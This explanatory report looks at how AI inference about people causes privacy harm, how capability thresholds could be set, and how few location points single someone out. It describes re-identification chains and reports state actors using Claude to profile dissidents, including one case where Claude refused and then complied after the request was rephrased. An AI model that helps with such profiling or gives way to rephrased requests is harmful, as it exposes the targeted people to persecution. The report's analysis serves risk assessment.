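# Capability thresholds for AI inference that causes privacy harm

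## The question and the terms it needs

General-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can infer facts about people that the material they are given does not state. A model can estimate where a photograph was taken even if the file has no location data. It can estimate someone's age, occupation and home town from a few months of their online comments, and if it can also search the web, it can sometimes find the real name behind the account. Developers and regulators who take this seriously have to decide how well a model must perform before it needs special precautions, and estimate when models will perform that well.

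### From a post to an injury

Suppose a woman posts on a cycling forum under a pseudonym that nothing on the site links to her real name. In one comment, she complains about a junction on her commute where she always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn, a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with Melbourne. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) uses this comment to show how a harmless remark can reveal where its writer lives. The rest of the case is invented. She also mentions night shifts on a children's ward and posts a picture of her bicycle on a balcony with a water tower behind it. A stranger who dislikes something she wrote copies two years of her posts into a general-purpose model and asks who she might be.

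Her posts are the evidence. In this report, an *inference* is a conclusion about a person that the evidence does not state. She never wrote that she lives in Melbourne or works as a nurse, and she may have taken care not to. It is especially easy to misjudge what photographs reveal. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that most people do not know a widely available tool can work out where their photographs were taken, even with the GPS data removed.

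Each correct inference about a person narrows the *candidate set*, which is everyone who still fits the inferences so far. "Lives in Melbourne" leaves a candidate set of several million, while "nurse on a children's ward who lives within sight of a particular water tower" might leave three. Broad categories narrow the set very little. Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, observes that he loses hardly any anonymity if someone learns only that he is an adult male in a large European city. Combinations of details narrow it much more, and a few rough locations can be enough to single a person out. *Unicity* measures this effect as the share of people in a dataset whose record is the only one that fits a given number of known points.

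Engineers who write internet standards call the candidate set an "anonymity set". *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) notes that who belongs to the set depends on what the observer already knows. The nurse may be one of hundreds to the stranger, but a colleague who has seen the ward's rota might need only the comment about night shifts to identify her. No single number therefore describes how exposed she is, and a claim about candidate sets has to specify whose knowledge it assumes.

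To get from a small candidate set to a name, the stranger usually needs something from outside the posts, such as a staff page, a list of race results or an electoral roll. These sources provide *auxiliary information*, meaning facts from outside a dataset that someone can match against it. *Re-identification* is the linking of a record or account without a name to a particular person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as two steps, profiling the anonymous person and then matching the profile to a known identity.

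*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each piece of information looks innocent. A researcher posts an acceptance email from a security conference, with the personal details masked, and says it is their first paper. Another of their posts praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the region they are posting from. The city has only one university. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations, which the researcher has no control over, so a reader can look up the university in the list and find the researcher's name.

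The chain can also lead to an address without a name. If the view from the balcony identifies the building, the stranger can wait outside without knowing the woman's name. *Doxing*, by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, similarly separates revealing who an anonymous person is from revealing details that let others contact or locate someone. (Doxing is publishing a person's identity or private details without consent, with intent to harm.) Either disclosure makes the other easier because, as Douglas points out, a name lets people search public records, and an address lets them watch a person's habits and movements.

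A name or an address harms nobody until someone acts on it, for example by going to the person's home or writing to the hospital. A test of a model can measure the early steps toward this harm but not the last step, someone acting on the information, which depends on how many people want to do harm and what obstacles they face.

But harm can begin well before the chain is complete. The stranger may announce that he is close to finding her, and the eSafety Commissioner notes that a threat of doxing can itself intimidate. She may stop posting because she suspects that somebody is piecing her life together. Cooper and colleagues hold that surveillance can harm people the observer cannot identify, including through anxiety and self-censorship. Once the stranger has narrowed the candidates to three, he can harass all three women, two of whom have never visited the forum. Even a wrong inference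 can hurt someone, and Cooper and colleagues list misattribution (attaching one person's data or communications to another) as a threat in its own right.

A patient investigator could have taken every one of these steps before language models existed, but models have made them cheaper. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that cost has protected many people from intelligence work more than secrecy has. The data was already online or for sale, but the skilled labour to search and connect it was expensive. Lermen and colleagues make the same argument about pseudonymous accounts, where a skilled investigator would also recognise the signals that models exploit. If they are right, the danger level is below "better than any human". A model that merely equals a competent investigator,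 at a small fraction of the cost, could expose a great many people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find.

### Inference, lookup and memorisation

Suppose the model's answer includes a true fact about the nurse. The model may have worked the fact out from her posts, which is inference. It may have found the fact already written down on the web, which is lookup. Or it may be repeating the fact from its training text, which is memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents partly along these lines, with the model serving as an inference engine, a search engine or a data store. In their example of lookup, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in the code of a web page. The tool did not have to infer the name, but it made the name easy to find, which matters because websites use such details in security questions.

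*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats the difference between memorisation and inference as fundamental. The difference matters in practice because, as Staab and colleagues explain, memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, while inference can work on any text someone gives the model, including a comment written this morning. Deleting the nurse's posts from the training data would prevent a model from reciting them, but not from drawing inferences if a stranger pasted them in. Taking down a staff page may prevent a lookup, but a model could still infer Melbourne from the mention of a hook turn.

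Inference also draws on memory, since a model must have learned that hook turns are characteristic of Melbourne. But this is general knowledge rather than information about the woman, and it would work equally well on a writer who first went online yesterday. "Memorisation" here means only stored information about the target.

The survey *SoK* (2023) describes how a researcher could tell whether a model remembered a person's attributes or inferred them from general patterns. The researcher trains a second model on the same data without that person's record, then repeats the attempt. If the first model recovers the attributes and the second cannot, the first was probably remembering them. If both succeed, general patterns were enough. Training a large model twice is rarely affordable, so testers look for cheaper evidence. When Anthropic tested whether models could locate people from a public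 collection of old tweets, it also gave the models some of the collection's pseudonyms without any tweets. A pseudonym on its own contains nothing to reason from, so a model that could locate those users would have to be recalling the collection.

In actual use, the three are combined. The stranger does not care which one produced the name, and the researcher's case in Chen and colleagues requires an inference about the university and then a lookup of the conference list. The distinction matters more to the tester, who has to disable web search, or at least control the queries, to measure how well a model infers. If the goal is to measure what a stranger could achieve with the finished product, the tester should leave search on and describe the result as a property of the whole system.

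### Narrow claims and reliable claims

"Precise" can describe a claim that is narrow or a method that is usually right. Anthropic uses both senses on a single page. It writes of fixing a target to a place and time "precisely enough" for further action, then scores models with a formula that combines "precision" with recall. A model can have one of these properties without the other, so they need separate words.

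*Resolution* is how narrow a claim is, and it can be given as a range such as "within 1 km" or "aged 30 to 34". "She lives in this building" has a much higher resolution than "she lives in Australia". *Precision* is the share of a model's claims that are right, and from here on this report doesn't use the word to mean narrowness. If a model names a home suburb for 50 people and gets 40 right, its precision at suburb resolution is 80 per cent.

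Precision usually falls as resolution becomes finer. Suppose a model marks one point on the map for each person. Everyone who lives within 1 km of their point also lives within 25 km of it, so the claim "within 25 km" must be right at least as often as the claim "within 1 km", and is normally right more often. A decision-maker therefore learns very little from a precision figure given without a resolution.

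*Location error* is the distance between the place a model names and the true place. If the model puts the nurse's flat 4 km from where it stands, the location error is 4 km. Only someone who already knows the true place can measure this error. The stranger doesn't know it, so he can't tell how far off the model is unless he checks its answer against something else. Precision therefore affects what he can safely act on.

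*Recall* is the share of all targets about whom the model makes a correct claim. In the example above, if the tester had supplied 200 people and the model had declined to answer for the other 150, its 40 correct answers would give a recall of 20 per cent. The two measures differ because the model can decline to answer. Lermen and colleagues let their system abstain, and they set a cut-off on its confidence. Raising the cut-off generally increases precision and lowers recall, because the system makes fewer claims and a larger share of them are correct.

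The figure that should worry people depends on the attack. A stranger targeting one woman wants to know whether the answer about her is right. Someone searching a whole forum for anyone they can find may accept very low recall, because 1 per cent of 100,000 accounts is still 1,000 people.

Neither figure means much without the *base rate*, which is how common an attribute is in the population under test. On a forum where nine in ten members are men, a program that always answers "male" has a precision of 90 per cent. To account for this in its test on tweets, Anthropic compared the models with a fixed guess of New York City, because the collection leaned towards users there. Base rates also matter when a model matches accounts to a list of names. If the list has two names and one is correct, a random guess is right half the time. Lermen and colleagues point out that if hardly any of the account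 holders are on the list, almost any name the system offers is likely to be wrong.

### Why anyone wants a threshold

Models improve at these tasks gradually. A new version places somewhat more photographs within a kilometre of their true location, or needs somewhat fewer comments to guess a person's profession, and there is no single point at which a harmless model becomes dangerous. Yet developers have to make yes-or-no decisions about each model, such as whether to release it on a given date, connect it to web search, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A developer cannot take the weights back once other people have copied them.

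A *capability threshold* is a level of measured model performance, set in advance, that triggers specified precautions. For example, a developer might commit to adding *safeguards* before release if a model locates more than a given share of ordinary home photographs to within 1 km. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from using or revealing an ability, such as refusals and misuse detection.

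AI companies already use capability thresholds for other dangers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework in which reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of a threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability" that signals both a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need for better ones. The capabilities it quotes from Anthropic concern weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research and destructive cyber attacks.

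Prespecifying the threshold matters because a developer with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the test results tolerable, and a number chosen months earlier is harder to argue with. A prespecified number also gives outsiders something to check. Any such number is arbitrary in the way a speed limit is, since a model just below it is nearly as capable as one just above, but it can still be a reasonable choice of when to act. That choice needs an argument connecting test scores to harm outside the test. For inference about people, the argument has to cover every link of the chain described above.

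Applying a threshold still requires judgement at the moment of decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises to act if a model crosses a threshold. It records that in 2025 several developers announced either that new models had set off early warning alerts or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. A commitment that applies only to a proven crossing does not cover these cases, so whoever writes one has to decide beforehand what an uncertain result will require.

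## Naming the harm and how exact an inference it takes

A developer who sets a threshold for inferring where a photograph was taken has to decide how close the inference must be, and the right distance depends on what someone would do with the answer. A man who wants to stand outside a woman's home needs to know her building, or at least her street. A security service compiling a list of likely dissidents can start with much less, such as a probable political opinion for each account. Harms differ in how exact and how recent the inference must be, how reliable it must be before someone would act on it, and how many people the attacker has to reach.

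### Stalking, assault and doxing

In September 2019 a man who lived about 30 km away attacked a 21-year-old pop singer at her home in Tokyo. SoraNews24 (2020) notes that Japanese performers and their agencies usually keep home addresses secret because of dangerous fans. The man enlarged selfies she had posted and studied the scenery reflected in her eyes. According to Euronews' *Stalker studied pop idol's pupil images to find her location, police say* (2019), an Associated Press report, he compared the reflections with Google Street View. He worked out which station she used, waited for her, followed her into her apartment building and molested her. Ryall reports in the *South China Morning Post* that a court sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

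He made the inference himself, without AI. It identified only a station, which thousands of people may use, but that was enough because he knew her face and could follow her the rest of the way. According to police, he also found her home from the pictures, so he may have had more than the station to go on. Still, a threshold that counts only inferences that identify a building as dangerous would miss attackers who can recognise their target and know part of her routine.

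Someone stalking one person can also tolerate mistakes. If a model offers three possible buildings, he can visit all three. He doesn't need fresh information either, since most people keep the same home and commute for months or years. But a photograph posted from a hotel or a concert helps him only while the person is still there.

Other stalkers have bought the information they needed. In October 1999, a former schoolmate shot Amy Boyer dead outside her workplace and then killed himself. He had paid an internet information broker, Docusearch, to find out where she worked, and the firm's subcontractor got the answer by calling her under a pretext. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a firm selling such information owes a duty of care to the person it concerns, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

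Doxing usually needs a name together with an address, workplace or telephone number. The publisher doesn't have to check any of it, and if the address is wrong, the people who live there get the visits and threats. Doxing often requires no inference. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* describes a Massachusetts man arrested after allegedly stalking and harassing a professor for seven years. He was accused of making a chatbot in her likeness that could give strangers her real home address and invite them over. He later agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, records that he was a former friend who had typed in her husband's name and workplace, her hobbies and the date of her mother's death. The chatbot spread information he already had, so no test of inference would have flagged it.

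### Exposure of health, sexuality, religion or politics

The attribute itself can be coarse here. "Gay", "pregnant" and "Falun Gong practitioner" each apply to many people, and they do damage once someone attaches them to a particular person.

In July 2021 *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, reported that a phone that regularly appeared at the home and office of the general secretary of the US bishops' conference had also used the gay dating app Grindr and visited gay bars. The general secretary resigned. The location records were bought commercially and identified a device rather than a person. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that a Catholic group in Colorado had spent millions of dollars on dating-app data to look for gay priests. Bought data provided most of the evidence against the general secretary, but the case also depended on two inferences: that the phone belonged to the man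 whose home and office it visited, and that its owner was gay.

Some of the records were about three years old, but their age did not protect him. Evidence of a person's sexuality or of a past abortion may be damaging for life, unlike a home address, which goes out of date when someone moves. How reliable the evidence must be to cause harm depends on the audience. A newspaper may want strong evidence before it publishes, while a family or an employer may act on a rumour.

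### Governments looking for opponents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest public account of governments using language models for surveillance. It covers operations by state-aligned groups, contractors and commercial surveillance vendors that the company identified and disrupted between January and July 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases it found, so the cases cannot show how common such use is. The company also sees what people ask its models to do far better than what happens afterwards. The outcomes it reports are mostly account closures, and it rarely knows whether anyone was arrested or hurt.

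Inference was central to several of the operations. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every finding. The project aimed to sort people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, and Iranians abroad, into groups such as supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic caught it at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the vendor later used its more intrusive services against real targets.

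An Iranian unit linked to the domestic security agencies ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. In China, a police academy student had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which included intercepting petitioners and summoning people for coercive talks. Claude refused at first but complied after the user rephrased the request.

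A fourth operation came closer to acting on its inferences. The user, who Anthropic believes with low confidence was a contractor for Chinese state security, had extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude matched identities across platforms and profiled people in Syria who might be persuaded to inform on Uyghur fighters, looking for signs of money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment. The user singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China, where the state could put pressure on them. Claude then helped draft approaches to them in Syrian Arabic, a language the user didn't know.

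In other cases, the information came from interception or theft, and Claude helped with the engineering. A single consultant in Mali used it to design a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks for the state intelligence service. The platform collects calls and text messages directly. It also has features for inferring secret meetings and recognising a speaker across different SIM cards, but these run on locally installed models, so banning the consultant did not shut the platform down. In Iran, a second unit used Claude to build a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested users' identities from social networks. Testing Claude's ability to make inferences would have given no warning of either case.

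Much of the rest involved looking up and compiling information. A Chinese religious affairs office assembled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures, which included their birth and immigration dates. Another Chinese bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Such details are useful for a few hours, and organisers usually publish them.

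A government can work with a less exact inference from a model than a private stalker needs. It can start with a probable attribute, because it can use identity registers, telephone records and police officers to find the person behind a suspicious account. It can also tolerate errors, because they do the agency almost no harm. If a fifth of the accounts on a watchlist belong to people with no interest in politics, those people suffer the consequences.

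### Fraud and wrongful accusation

Fraud usually depends on volume. A criminal posing as a bank needs to know which bank the victim uses and perhaps one convincing personal detail, and a wrong guess only means that a message gets no reply. So far, criminals have mostly used stolen data. Anthropic describes a French-speaking operator who used Claude to help develop a shop for stolen payment cards that included cardholders' personal details and an interactive map of their addresses. He also combined several leaked French datasets into a searchable service, including one with bank details from about 400,000 telecom records. Inference could add what a stolen file lacks, such as who has an elderly parent or whose son is travelling, which matters because a false emergency call about the son works best while he is still away.

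A wrongful accusation is different because it only has to be believed to do harm. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Reddit users compared pictures of the suspects with a photograph of a missing university student and decided that he was one of them. His family received abuse. He had nothing to do with the attack, and searchers recovered his body a few days later. People made that faulty inference, but automated matching can cause the same kind of harm at scale. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because the credit reporting company TransUnion, which had compared only first and last names, flagged him on a credit report as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers.

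An accuser may also know that the charge is false. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and Claude refused. The request required no skill at inference. A test can instead measure unintentional errors, by counting how often a model confidently gives a wrong name when it should have declined to answer.

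### The requirements side by side

The entries below are judgements drawn from these cases and from what each kind of attacker has to do. Nobody has measured them.

| Harm | Resolution needed | Reliability needed | How recent | Number of targets | What did the damage in known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking and assault | A building; a street or station if the attacker can recognise and follow the person | Moderate, since he can check several places | Months for a home or commute, hours for an event | Usually one | Human inference (Tokyo, 2019); bought data (New Hampshire, 1999) |
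| Doxing | A name with an address, workplace or number | Low for the publisher, who need not check | Months to years | One to hundreds | Facts the stalker already knew (Massachusetts) |
| Exposure of a sensitive attribute | A broad category tied to one identified person | Enough for the audience to believe it | Often years | One to thousands | Bought location data, completed by human inference (United States, 2021) |
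| State targeting | A probable attribute to draw up a list; an identity and a place to detain someone | Low for the list, higher for an arrest | Days to months; hours for a protest | Dozens to millions | Model inference, lookup, interception and theft (2026) |
| Fraud | A bank, employer or relative | Low, since failed attempts are cheap | Days to years | Thousands | Stolen records (2026) |
| Wrongful accusation | One name | None; others only have to believe it | Days after an event, or years in a database | One to thousands | Faulty human inference (Boston, 2013); crude name matching (2011) |

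A threshold stated as a distance, such as "within 1 km", fits the first row well and the others poorly. State targeting and fraud don't require each inference to be very exact, and they involve very large numbers of people, so a mediocre model that is cheap to run can be dangerous. Anthropic's cases are consistent with this, since all the surveillance operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its more capable Fable or Mythos class.

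### What US law counts as an injury

Courts and regulators in the United States use different tests to decide when a loss of privacy counts as an injury. To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups argued that the government was likely to intercept their conversations with contacts abroad, and that they were already spending money to avoid it. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and that money spent guarding against surveillance the plaintiffs only feared did not count as an injury.

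Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of false alert, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court ruled five to four that those 1,853 had suffered a concrete injury, similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had not, because the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files. The majority accepted that intangible harms can be concrete, including the disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs). A serious and imminent risk may justify an order to stop the conduct, but someone seeking damages must show that the risk materialised or that living with it caused a separate injury.

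Under this reasoning, the legal injury would come well after the inference itself. If a company used a model to infer that a customer was pregnant and told no one, she would probably struggle to win damages in a federal court. If the company told her employer, her case would look much more like the disclosures that courts have long recognised as injuries.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act earlier. It may treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In August 2022 it sued Kochava, a data broker, for selling location data that could reveal visits to abortion clinics, places of worship and domestic violence shelters. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 but allowed the agency to amend it. The judge accepted that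 an invasion of privacy can itself be a substantial injury but found the one alleged not severe enough, partly because a buyer would have to infer anything sensitive from the data. A phone that went to a cancer clinic twice might belong to a patient, a relative or a drug company's sales representative. In January 2024 the FTC reached a settlement barring another broker, X-Mode, from sharing or selling sensitive location data. The next month, the judge in the Kochava case allowed a more detailed complaint to proceed.

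The first Kochava ruling discounted the injury because inferences from the data were uncertain. A model that could combine the clinic visits with a person's posts would make those inferences less uncertain, so data that a court considers harmless one year could become revealing a few years later, even if no one adds a record to it.

Solove and Citron have argued that courts should recognise the injury sooner. *Risk and Anxiety* (2018) covers data breaches, where a thief may wait years before using a stolen record and the victim may never be able to trace the fraud to the leak. They point out that courts already compensate some people for risk, such as patients who need medical monitoring after exposure to a toxic substance, and that courts in other areas of law accept anxiety as a harm. People whose data has leaked spend time and money guarding against misuse and may put off decisions because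 of the leak. In *Privacy Harms* (2022), they add that many privacy violations harm a great many people slightly, which makes each individual claim look trivial.

Treating added risk as an injury is seriously difficult to extend to inference, because almost everyone who has posted online runs some added risk from a capable model. If any added risk counts, every release injures millions and the idea can't separate one model from another. The answer is to consider how large the risk is, which is easier for developers than for courts. A court has to decide whether a particular plaintiff has suffered enough to be compensated, while a developer choosing a threshold can treat a small chance of assault across a large population as an expected number of assaults, without knowing who the victims will be.

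### Which inferences people accept

Researchers can also find out what counts as harm by asking the people concerned. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws inferences about people from their ChatGPT histories, and showed the results to 18 regular users in the United States. Each participant rated about twelve inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants chose half of the inferences they rated, and the tool chose the other half, taking those it scored as most sensitive.

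The participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected. One participant, on seeing that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated, objected less to the conclusion than to its being possible to draw it from her chats at all.

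Participants were uncomfortable more often with inferences they judged inaccurate than with those they judged accurate. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inaccurate inferences (about two in three) and 15 of the 166 accurate ones (about one in eleven). The accurate inferences that made them uncomfortable included a conclusion about gender identity drawn from a question about legal records, and details of unpublished research.

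Average comfort varied widely with the recipient. It was 3.75 when the AI platform itself would use the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. The questionnaire paired each recipient with its own typical use, so Monteiro and colleagues cannot say how much of the drop was due to the recipient and how much to the purpose. Inferences about relationships made respondents most cautious, and inferences about interests least.

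The study is weak evidence about the harms in the table. Its eighteen participants were mostly young, familiar with AI and willing to run their chat histories through a research tool, so they do not represent the public. They were also not asked about stalkers, hostile relatives or the police. The study does suggest that a list of forbidden topics would be a poor guide to what people mind, since the same person may welcome an inference in her own chat window but resent an advertiser having it.

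### Whether models add anything

Many of the cases above happened without a language model, which supports the objection that a model adds little to what attackers can already do. Data brokers sell location histories, criminals trade stolen records, and people-search sites sell home addresses, often for a few dollars. In June 2025 a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. According to an FBI affidavit, the man charged with the murders had notebooks that listed people-search sites. If an attacker already knows an American homeowner's name, a model that can find the address helps him very little.

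Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. The Chinese, Iranian and Malian operations targeted dissidents, minorities and exiles, as those governments had done before.

But a people-search site is of little use without a name or telephone number. The stranger on the cycling forum has neither, but a model may be able to infer a name from the posts he copied, and he can then buy the rest. The broker therefore makes the model more dangerous to pseudonymous writers and people in unlabelled photographs. People-search sites also rely heavily on US public records, whereas a model can work on a post from a country that has no such industry.

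Klein's remark also concerns organisations that already employed analysts, for which lower cost can mean more victims within the same groups. According to Anthropic, the religious affairs operation shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month, and its targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens. In Anthropic's tests on simulated social media, a model took about 11 minutes to assess material that an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read.

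The bigger change would be for people who never had analysts, such as an abusive former partner, a small extremist group or a man with a grudge against a stranger online. Anthropic argues that easier targeting could let such attackers do things they could not do before. This is plausible, and the tests support it as a claim about ability, but the documented cases do not yet show this happening. The stalkers in those cases relied on their own patience, a paid broker or personal acquaintance. Private misuse would be harder to discover than a state operation running through thousands of prompts, so the lack of cases is only modestly reassuring.

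The useful measure for a threshold is therefore how much a model adds to what a particular attacker could already do with a search engine and a broker's subscription. It adds almost nothing when the target is a named homeowner in Minnesota, but may add a great deal when the target is the nurse. The amount also depends on which other models are available. Klein told Axios that some actors switched to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way, so a developer's precautions will be less effective against a determined government than against someone who gives up after the first refusal.

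## How a few coarse locations single out one person

A model that works out where a photograph was taken gives its user one place and perhaps a rough time. The best evidence of how few such points can single someone out comes from mobile phone records rather than AI. Researchers have used those records to count how many people's movements match a few known places and times.

### Counting the traces that fit

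A phone network records which antenna handles each call or text message. One subscriber's records form a *trace*, in which each point is a place and a time. The place is known only to within the area the antenna serves, which may be a few streets in a city centre or several villages in the country.

In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues used such records to measure how distinctive people's movements are. They had 15 months of data on 1.5 million people, according to MIT Media Lab's *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*. *Mapping the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Mobile Phone Data for Development* (2018) reports that the subscribers lived in a small Western country and that the data gave their locations by the hour, at the resolution of the antennas.

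To run the test, the researchers pick a person from the dataset and draw a few points at random from that person's trace. They then search the whole dataset for traces that contain all of those points. The person's own trace always does, and if no other trace does, the points have singled that person out. The researchers repeat this for many people and work out the share they could single out, which is the dataset's unicity for that number of points:

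U(p) = n₁ / n

Here p is the number of points drawn from each trace, n is the number of people tested, and n₁ is the number of those people whose points fit exactly one trace in the dataset. With four points, unicity was 95 per cent.

So few points are enough because each one rules out most of the people who fit the others. Suppose that in a dataset of 1 million people, 500, or one in 2,000, have a record at the antenna beside the nurse's hospital between three and four o'clock one morning. A second point, at a market across the city the following Saturday, also fits one person in 2,000. If the two points were unrelated, we would expect only about 0.25 other people to fit both, so the nurse would probably be unique already. In practice the points are related, because people who live in the same suburb and take the same train repeatedly appear together, so it often takes a third or fourth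 point to separate them.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, studied which features of people's movements make them distinctive. In three months of phone records on 1 million people, more than 85 per cent of the records in the average trace came from ten antennas. Shuffling the times and places within each person's trace hardly changed unicity, so people are distinctive mainly because of which places they use and how often, and much less because of when they are there. When the researchers replaced each person's antennas with others scattered at random across the country, unicity was higher than in the real data, because real people's antennas cluster around their homes, which makes neighbours' traces similar.

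When location records are finer, fewer points are needed to single someone out. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, studied a public dataset of GPS traces from 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. One random point singled out about 13 per cent of them, two points about 97 per cent, and three nearly everyone. The publishers had tried to protect these people by hiding the city and dates, but Mishra and colleagues recovered both.

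### How much coarser records help

According to the MIT Media Lab page, even coarse datasets give people little anonymity, so making records less exact before sharing them offers little protection. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) likewise reports that, in the 2013 study, blurring place or time did little to increase the information needed to single someone out.

A simple rule illustrates how slow such a decline could be. Suppose unicity fell as the one-tenth power of the coarsening:

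U(c) = U(1) × c^(−1/10)

U(1) is the unicity of the original records, and U(c) is the unicity after they are made c times coarser. Making the records ten times coarser would multiply unicity by about 0.79, so 95 per cent would become 75 per cent. Halving unicity would require making the records 2^10, or about a thousand, times coarser. A publisher could do that by merging antennas into groups of 32 and hours into blocks of 32, but this would ruin the data for most purposes.

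Measurements from Shenzhen, a very densely populated Chinese city, show where this rule works and where it fails. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, grouped the city's phone antennas into square blocks 2.8 km across. Shenzhen had 3,036 antenna sites in 1,952 square kilometres, so an average block would contain about twelve of them. The one-tenth rule predicts that making locations twelve times coarser leaves 78 per cent of the original unicity.

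With eight known points, unicity fell from 80 to 64 per cent, close to the 62 per cent the rule predicts. With four, it fell from 75 to 40 per cent, far below the predicted figure of about 59. A twelvefold coarsening had nearly halved unicity, which under the rule should take a thousandfold coarsening. The rule has no term for the number of known points, even though that number matters a great deal. Blurring works fairly well against someone who knows a little about the target, but much less well against someone who knows a lot.

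A larger study, *There goes Wally* (Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2018), also found a steeper decline than the rule predicts. Making timestamps 12 times coarser, or places 25 times coarser, cut the chance of a unique match by up to a factor of four. The one-tenth power is therefore a poor basis for deciding how coarse data must be to be safe. It may hold for an attacker with many points, but it understates how much coarsening protects against an attacker with only a few.

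Publishers can also split each person's trace into shorter ones. The 2015 survey describes work showing that giving each user a new random identifier every six hours greatly reduces the share of unique traces. Someone who knows where a person was on Monday morning and Thursday night can then no longer look for both points in the same trace, but researchers can no longer follow one person through a week either.

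### Why Shenzhen came out lower

Even before the blurring, four points singled out only about 75 per cent of people in Shenzhen, compared with 95 per cent in the 2013 study. With more points, the share levelled off near 80 per cent. The Shenzhen data covered 4.57 million subscribers over 34 days.

Much of the difference probably comes from people who rarely used their phones. Only 37 per cent of the Shenzhen subscribers made or received at least one call a day on average, compared with 80 per cent in an earlier American study. Yin and colleagues suggest that people made fewer calls, had several numbers or left some numbers almost unused. A phone with three records in a month is hard to distinguish from others, however many points an attacker asks for. This would also explain why unicity stopped rising.

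A comparison limited to frequent callers supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues took the places where each person's phone appeared most often, usually starting with home and work. Among frequent callers, the top two places singled out 17 per cent of people in Shenzhen and 15 per cent in the United States, and the top three singled out 49 and 50 per cent. Without the inactive phones, the two populations look almost the same, though Yin and colleagues treat the match as a coincidence until someone tests other regions.

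Population density may also contribute. De Montjoye and colleagues had expected their result to hold in denser places, because operators put up more antennas there, so each covers a smaller area. Yin and colleagues suspect that the extra antennas do not fully make up for the extra people. But density can't be the whole explanation, since among the five American cities they compared, the denser ones tended to have more people who were unique. Yin and colleagues could not separate the causes because they lacked the 2013 study's figures on antennas and population. A decision-maker should therefore not apply a unicity figure from one country to another without checking how people there use their phones.

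### Whether a bigger crowd hides people

The Shenzhen dataset was three times as large as the one from 2013. A long dispute over dataset size began with *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), in which De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of credit card payments by 1.1 million people and found that four purchases singled out 90 per cent of them.

Khaled El Emam, who researches electronic health information at the University of Ottawa, objected that these people were only a sample. In *Is it safe to anonymize data?* (2015), he points out that a shopper who is unique among one bank's customers may have an exact match at another bank. He argues that researchers have to estimate how many people are unique in the whole population to find the real risk. He declared a financial interest in a company that makes anonymisation software.

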